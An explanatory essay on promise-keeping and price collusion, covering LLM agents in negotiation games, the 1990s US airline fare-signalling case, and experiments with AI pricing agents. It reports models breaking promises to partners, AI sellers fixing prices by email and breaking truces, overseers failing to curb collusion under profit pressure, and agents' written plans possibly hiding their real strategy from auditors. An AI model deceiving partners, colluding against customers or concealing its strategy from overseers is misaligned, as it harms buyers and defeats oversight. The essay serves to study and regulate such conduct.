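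Promises may have restrained o3. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale when players couldn't talk, but by only 0.65 when they could negotiate, a difference that could have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

Some broken promises must have been accidents, because the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. A model that promised to support an ally's attack and then wrote an invalid order would leave the ally as exposed as if it had lied.

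Agents' words and actions are easier to compare in simpler games. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group. With no messages and no manager, Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 99.7 per cent, Gemini 96 per cent, DeepSeek 64 per cent, Grok 16 per cent and Qwen 0 per cent. When the agents could talk, Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 19 of them (13.3 per cent), about ten times the rate of any other model.

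Selfishness and dishonesty did not go together in that experiment. Grok rarely cooperated, but its deception rate was only 0.9 per cent, so others could at least plan around its refusal. Qwen's default behaviour was worse than Grok's, and it gave nothing when it played without communicating. But it kept 124 of its promises, so they were of some use in predicting what it would do.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Gemini announced that it would cooperate in the next round, and both agents then did. GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both agents then cooperated. Mistral proposed cooperation, but both agents then defected. Claude proposed that both cooperate, then defected while its partner kept to the proposal. In another round, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so it seems to have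 confused the two options. These are selected exchanges, so they do not show that one model is more honest than another.

Announcing bad news honestly can also help. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one agent in a silent game defected to test its opponent. The two then fell out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. In a game with messages, both agents defected for two rounds, but one announced that it was defecting "this round" and hoped to cooperate afterwards. Both cooperated in the next round and mostly kept cooperating until the end. The message let the other agent treat the defection as temporary. But a dishonest agent could misuse such excuses, just as a dishonest car could misuse corrections to its path.

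### What punishment needs in order to work

Punishment deters a broken promise only if the players will meet again. Suppose breaking a promise gains an agent 10 points at once, but the other players then withhold cooperation worth 2 points on each later turn. Breaking the promise gains the agent more than it loses only if fewer than five turns remain, which is why the patient deviator in Diplomacy waited until late in the game. Two cars that meet once at a junction have no later turns together, so a broken promise goes unpunished unless someone else keeps a record for the next driver.

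Any such record depends on stable identities. The seven players in Diplomacy keep their countries throughout, so a victim knows whom to punish. A software agent that can open a new account after each betrayal starts again with a clean record. An online market could discourage this by requiring a deposit or limiting what new accounts can do, but that would also burden honest newcomers.

The other players also have to see the moves and know what was promised. If the victim in the example notices only half of all broken promises, honesty benefits the agent only when more than ten turns remain, instead of five. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem because their contracts list the permitted moves and everyone sees the orders afterwards. Promises in ordinary language are much harder to check, as the errors in the Cicero study show.

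Even if agents could see every broken promise, they couldn't tell from that alone why it was broken, so opponents that punished each one until the end of the game would also punish honest partners who gave invalid orders by accident. Punishing for a shorter time, or only after several broken promises, would be more lenient toward honest partners but also toward deliberate cheats.

Punishment can also enforce agreements that harm others, so competing companies could use it to hold each other to an agreed higher price.

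## Airlines that announced future fares to one another

Competing companies can also use announcements to agree on higher prices. In a civil suit, the US Justice Department (1992) accused eight large airlines of doing this. It also sued the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which ran a fare database and was owned by a group of airlines that included all eight.

The airlines denied breaking the law, and the case never went to trial. The most detailed account is therefore the Justice Department's own explanation of the settlement, *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994).

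### How the database carried messages

Airlines sent ATP their fare changes at least once every working day. ATP passed the changes on to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. An airline could attach three things to a fare:

- a first ticket date, when the fare was due to go on sale;
- a last ticket date, when it was due to be withdrawn;
- a footnote code, such as "A" or "32", which identified the note containing the dates.

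An airline that used the same code on several routes showed its rivals that it was treating those routes as a package. It did not have to keep to the dates it announced. Suppose airline A wants to raise fares by $20 on ten routes that B and C also fly.

| Date | What the airlines do |
|---|---|
| 1 May | A files the higher fares with a first ticket date of 15 May and one footnote code. Its old fares stay on sale. |
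| 3 May | B files the same increase for the same date. C files it on only six routes. |
| 8 May | A postpones its increase to 22 May. It also files cheap fares on a route where C makes a lot of money, using the same code. |
| 10 May | C files the increase on the other four routes, and A withdraws the cheap fares. B and C also move their dates to 22 May. |
| 22 May | All three airlines start charging the higher fares. |

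If C had held out, A could have withdrawn the increase without losing any sales on the ten routes. The Justice Department describes similar negotiations that lasted several weeks. A Continental employee wrote that increases "can be delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other airlines. The airlines were using first ticket dates to seek agreement, although the dates looked like statements of what each airline intended to do.

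Airlines could remove discounts in a similar way. In April 1989 American offered cheap fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta then offered them on all its flights. American matched Delta but set a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same fares, with the same last ticket date and code, for flights between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The Justice Department says the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

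### What the agreements cost travellers

The Justice Department identified more than 50 agreements. One affected 400 routes, and an economist estimated that it cost travellers at least $11 million on 29 of those routes.

The total is much less certain. Anne Bingaman, who led the department's antitrust division, put it at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. According to the Roanoke Times (1994), that figure is based on travellers paying an extra $8 a ticket, which implies about 240 million tickets. MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994), which summarises the department's press release, puts the total at over $1 billion.

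American Airlines' top lawyer said that the practices had "benefited the traveling public". Advance notice can help, because a traveller who knows that a fare will rise on 15 May can buy a ticket before then. But the Justice Department found that ticket dates were wrong 54 per cent of the time. In 13 per cent of cases the airline withdrew the fare early, and in 28 per cent the fare was still on sale at least 15 days after its last ticket date, so travellers who hurried to meet a deadline often had no need to.

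The dates were still useful to the airlines, which negotiated by changing them. The airlines had software that sorted every change into daily reports. Travel agents could not follow the negotiation, because their screens showed one route at a time and left out the footnote codes.

Airlines began posting fare changes in advance because the government, which regulated fares until the late 1970s, required it. Bingaman said this history would have made it hard to convince a jury that the airlines had committed a crime, so the department brought only a civil case.

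### Why free announcements made agreement easier

Suppose airlines A and B each sell 500 tickets a day on a route at $200. If both raise the fare to $220 and keep their passengers, each earns another $10,000 a day. If A raises its fare alone, 200 of its passengers switch to B. A loses the $150 profit it made on each of them and gains $20 from each of the other 300, so it is $24,000 a day worse off.

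If A waits two days to see whether B follows, a failed attempt costs A $48,000, which would take almost five days of higher fares at both airlines to recover. With a first ticket date, a failed attempt costs nothing, so A can keep proposing increases until B accepts one.

B's reply is also cheap talk. B would like A to believe that it will raise its fare, even if it plans to stay at $200 and take A's passengers. But A would see B's fare within a day and could cut its own in response. This threat of punishment makes B's promise believable, as in Diplomacy. Everyone can see whether an airline is keeping to the agreement, which helps the airlines and harms their customers.

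Suppose instead that A makes a binding announcement, guaranteeing that its $200 fare will stay on sale until 30 June. Travellers can take their time to decide, and A can't withdraw the guarantee if B offers to raise fares together. A binding announcement of a higher fare would be less useful to travellers and could still invite B to follow, but it would be risky because A would have to charge that fare even if B stayed at $200.

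*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets out a test of this difference with AI sellers. It predicts that sellers' behaviour will match a signal backed by a bond, but that their free announcements will reveal nothing about what they will do.

### What the settlement stopped

Six airlines and ATP agreed to the ten-year settlement in 1994. United and USAir had already accepted similar terms. The main rule required airlines to put any fare they posted on sale immediately. American asked the Justice Department how the rules would apply to particular tactics, and the department's answers became part of the court record.

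| Announcement | Cost to the airline if rivals don't follow | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| A higher fare that goes on sale in two weeks | None | Banned |
| A higher fare on sale beside an identical cheaper one | None, because nobody would buy it | Banned |
| A higher fare that replaces the old one on Friday and is withdrawn on Sunday | A weekend's lost sales | Allowed |
| A one-day fare cut on a route that matters to a rival | A day's cheap sales | Allowed |
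| A general statement that rising costs will push up fares | None | Allowed without dates, amounts or routes |
| A widely advertised end date for a sale | Does not depend on rivals | Allowed |

The settlement also banned footnote codes that carried no information for customers and barred ATP from showing fare changes to airlines before sending them to the reservation systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994) quotes a travel agency president who could not think of "a single problem", although some travel agents and consumer groups had feared that people would miss sales if airlines could not freely post end dates.

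The weekend increase was a more serious weakness. The Justice Department allowed it because the airline risked losing sales for at least 24 hours, but few people bought tickets at weekends. If A and B each sold only 100 tickets a day on those days and the same share of passengers switched, a failed two-day attempt would cost A $9,600 instead of $48,000. A magazine editor told the Los Angeles Times that the rules would work only if they banned weekend increases.

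Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared the parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with those it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, and airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. The airlines may have learned to negotiate with current fares instead of future ones.

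Some signalling through the database may have continued. Air Freight News' *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion* reports that American paid a $3 million fine in 2004 for violating the settlement and agreed to follow its terms for another seven years. The Justice Department later accused JetBlue of "flashing", which means posting a fare change and quickly cancelling it to send a rival a message. It said JetBlue did this in February 2020 to press Southwest to raise a cheaper fare between Boston and Baltimore. A JetBlue manager denied that his team had been trying to signal about prices.

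### AI sellers with and without messages

Researchers can test the effect of messages directly by giving AI sellers a way to communicate and then removing it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In the basic version, each seller could send the others one message per round for 30 rounds. Nobody told the sellers to use the messages to fix prices.

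| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, sellers asked for higher prices and their prices became more alike. But the evidence that buyers paid more is weak, because there were only ten sessions of each kind and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first two trade prices overlap. Sellers also did not profit more with messages. At those average prices, their profits imply roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, so the higher asking prices may have driven buyers away. Buyers can lose from collusion even when sellers gain nothing, because they miss purchases that would have benefited both sides.

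The overseer reduced prices when the sellers were under no other pressure. The researchers warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if caught colluding. But when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, the overseer made almost no difference. That message also mentioned a score based on average prices, so some sellers may have raised prices to protect their score rather than because of an agreement.

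Agreements between AI sellers can also collapse quickly. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, an AI safety company, three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price truces across all runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Customers benefit when such agreements fail, so a seller that keeps its agreements with competitors could be worse for them.

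Many AI sellers reach high prices without sending any messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which language models did this while interacting only through their prices. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) also found prices above the competitive level when nobody had told the agents to collude. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five AI firms chose how much to produce, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive benchmark.

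Simpler learning programs can also collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied pairs of programs given only market prices and their own profits. In 36 per cent of simulations, each program learned to punish price cuts so effectively that neither could gain by cutting its price.

Whether agents keep prices high depends partly on how companies set them up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical goods in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, with the cheaper seller getting every customer. Agents that saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and chose a new price each period could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only occasionally moved towards the competitive level. The experiment shows that a ban on messages would not be enough to keep prices competitive.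 It doesn't show how much the visible price history mattered, because the two designs differ in several ways.

### When an announcement becomes an agreement

US competition law treats these cases differently because the Sherman Act, the main law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. *Communication among Competitors* (2022) describes a clear example of an agreement, in which rivals meet to set prices and then each does what it promised. It treats public statements by companies that watch each other's prices as very different.

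The emails in the vending machine test are more like the meeting, because one model proposed a minimum price and the others accepted. Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, though it later moved towards similar arrangements. Agents that only watch each other's prices leave no messages showing an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" for their results because collusion has a specific legal meaning.

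Rivals can form an illegal agreement without communicating with each other. In *Algorithmic price fixing*, Hovenkamp explains that the law recognises "hub and spoke" cartels, in which each company agrees separately with the same organiser. He considers a firm that sells an AI pricing tool to competing sellers, who report their costs and prices to it. Such a tool could coordinate the sellers' plans without any public announcement.

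Sellers could also end up using the same language model without sharing any data. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) uses a theoretical model to study how this can make collusion easier. It would be harder to call this an agreement if each seller had simply chosen a popular language model.

### Who should see a seller's plans

A public announcement can still be of little use to customers. Travellers could not buy a fare that had yet to go on sale, and a fare that JetBlue posted and quickly cancelled would have been useful mainly to rivals. The settlement therefore also stopped airlines from negotiating detailed increases through press releases, even though anyone can read them.

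A sensible rule would be for AI sellers to announce future prices only to customers, and only when they have to honour them. Rivals would still see the announcements, but could not use them to negotiate because the seller could not withdraw them. Keeping future prices secret from competitors protects customers, even though drone companies' similar secrecy about their flights makes the sky less safe.

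A regulator may still need to see plans that competitors should not see. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), each pricing agent writes a plan for several periods and gets it back before its next decision. A company could keep such plans for an auditor without showing them to competitors. If an agent wrote "match any increase and punish any cut", the auditor would learn more from that plan than from the agent's current price.

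But the plan might leave out the agent's real strategy, and two agents can keep prices high even if neither plan mentions cooperation. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors must examine how a company deploys an agent as well as its instructions and the underlying model. An auditor could run copies of the agent against likely rivals, with and without access to their past prices, and see where prices settle.
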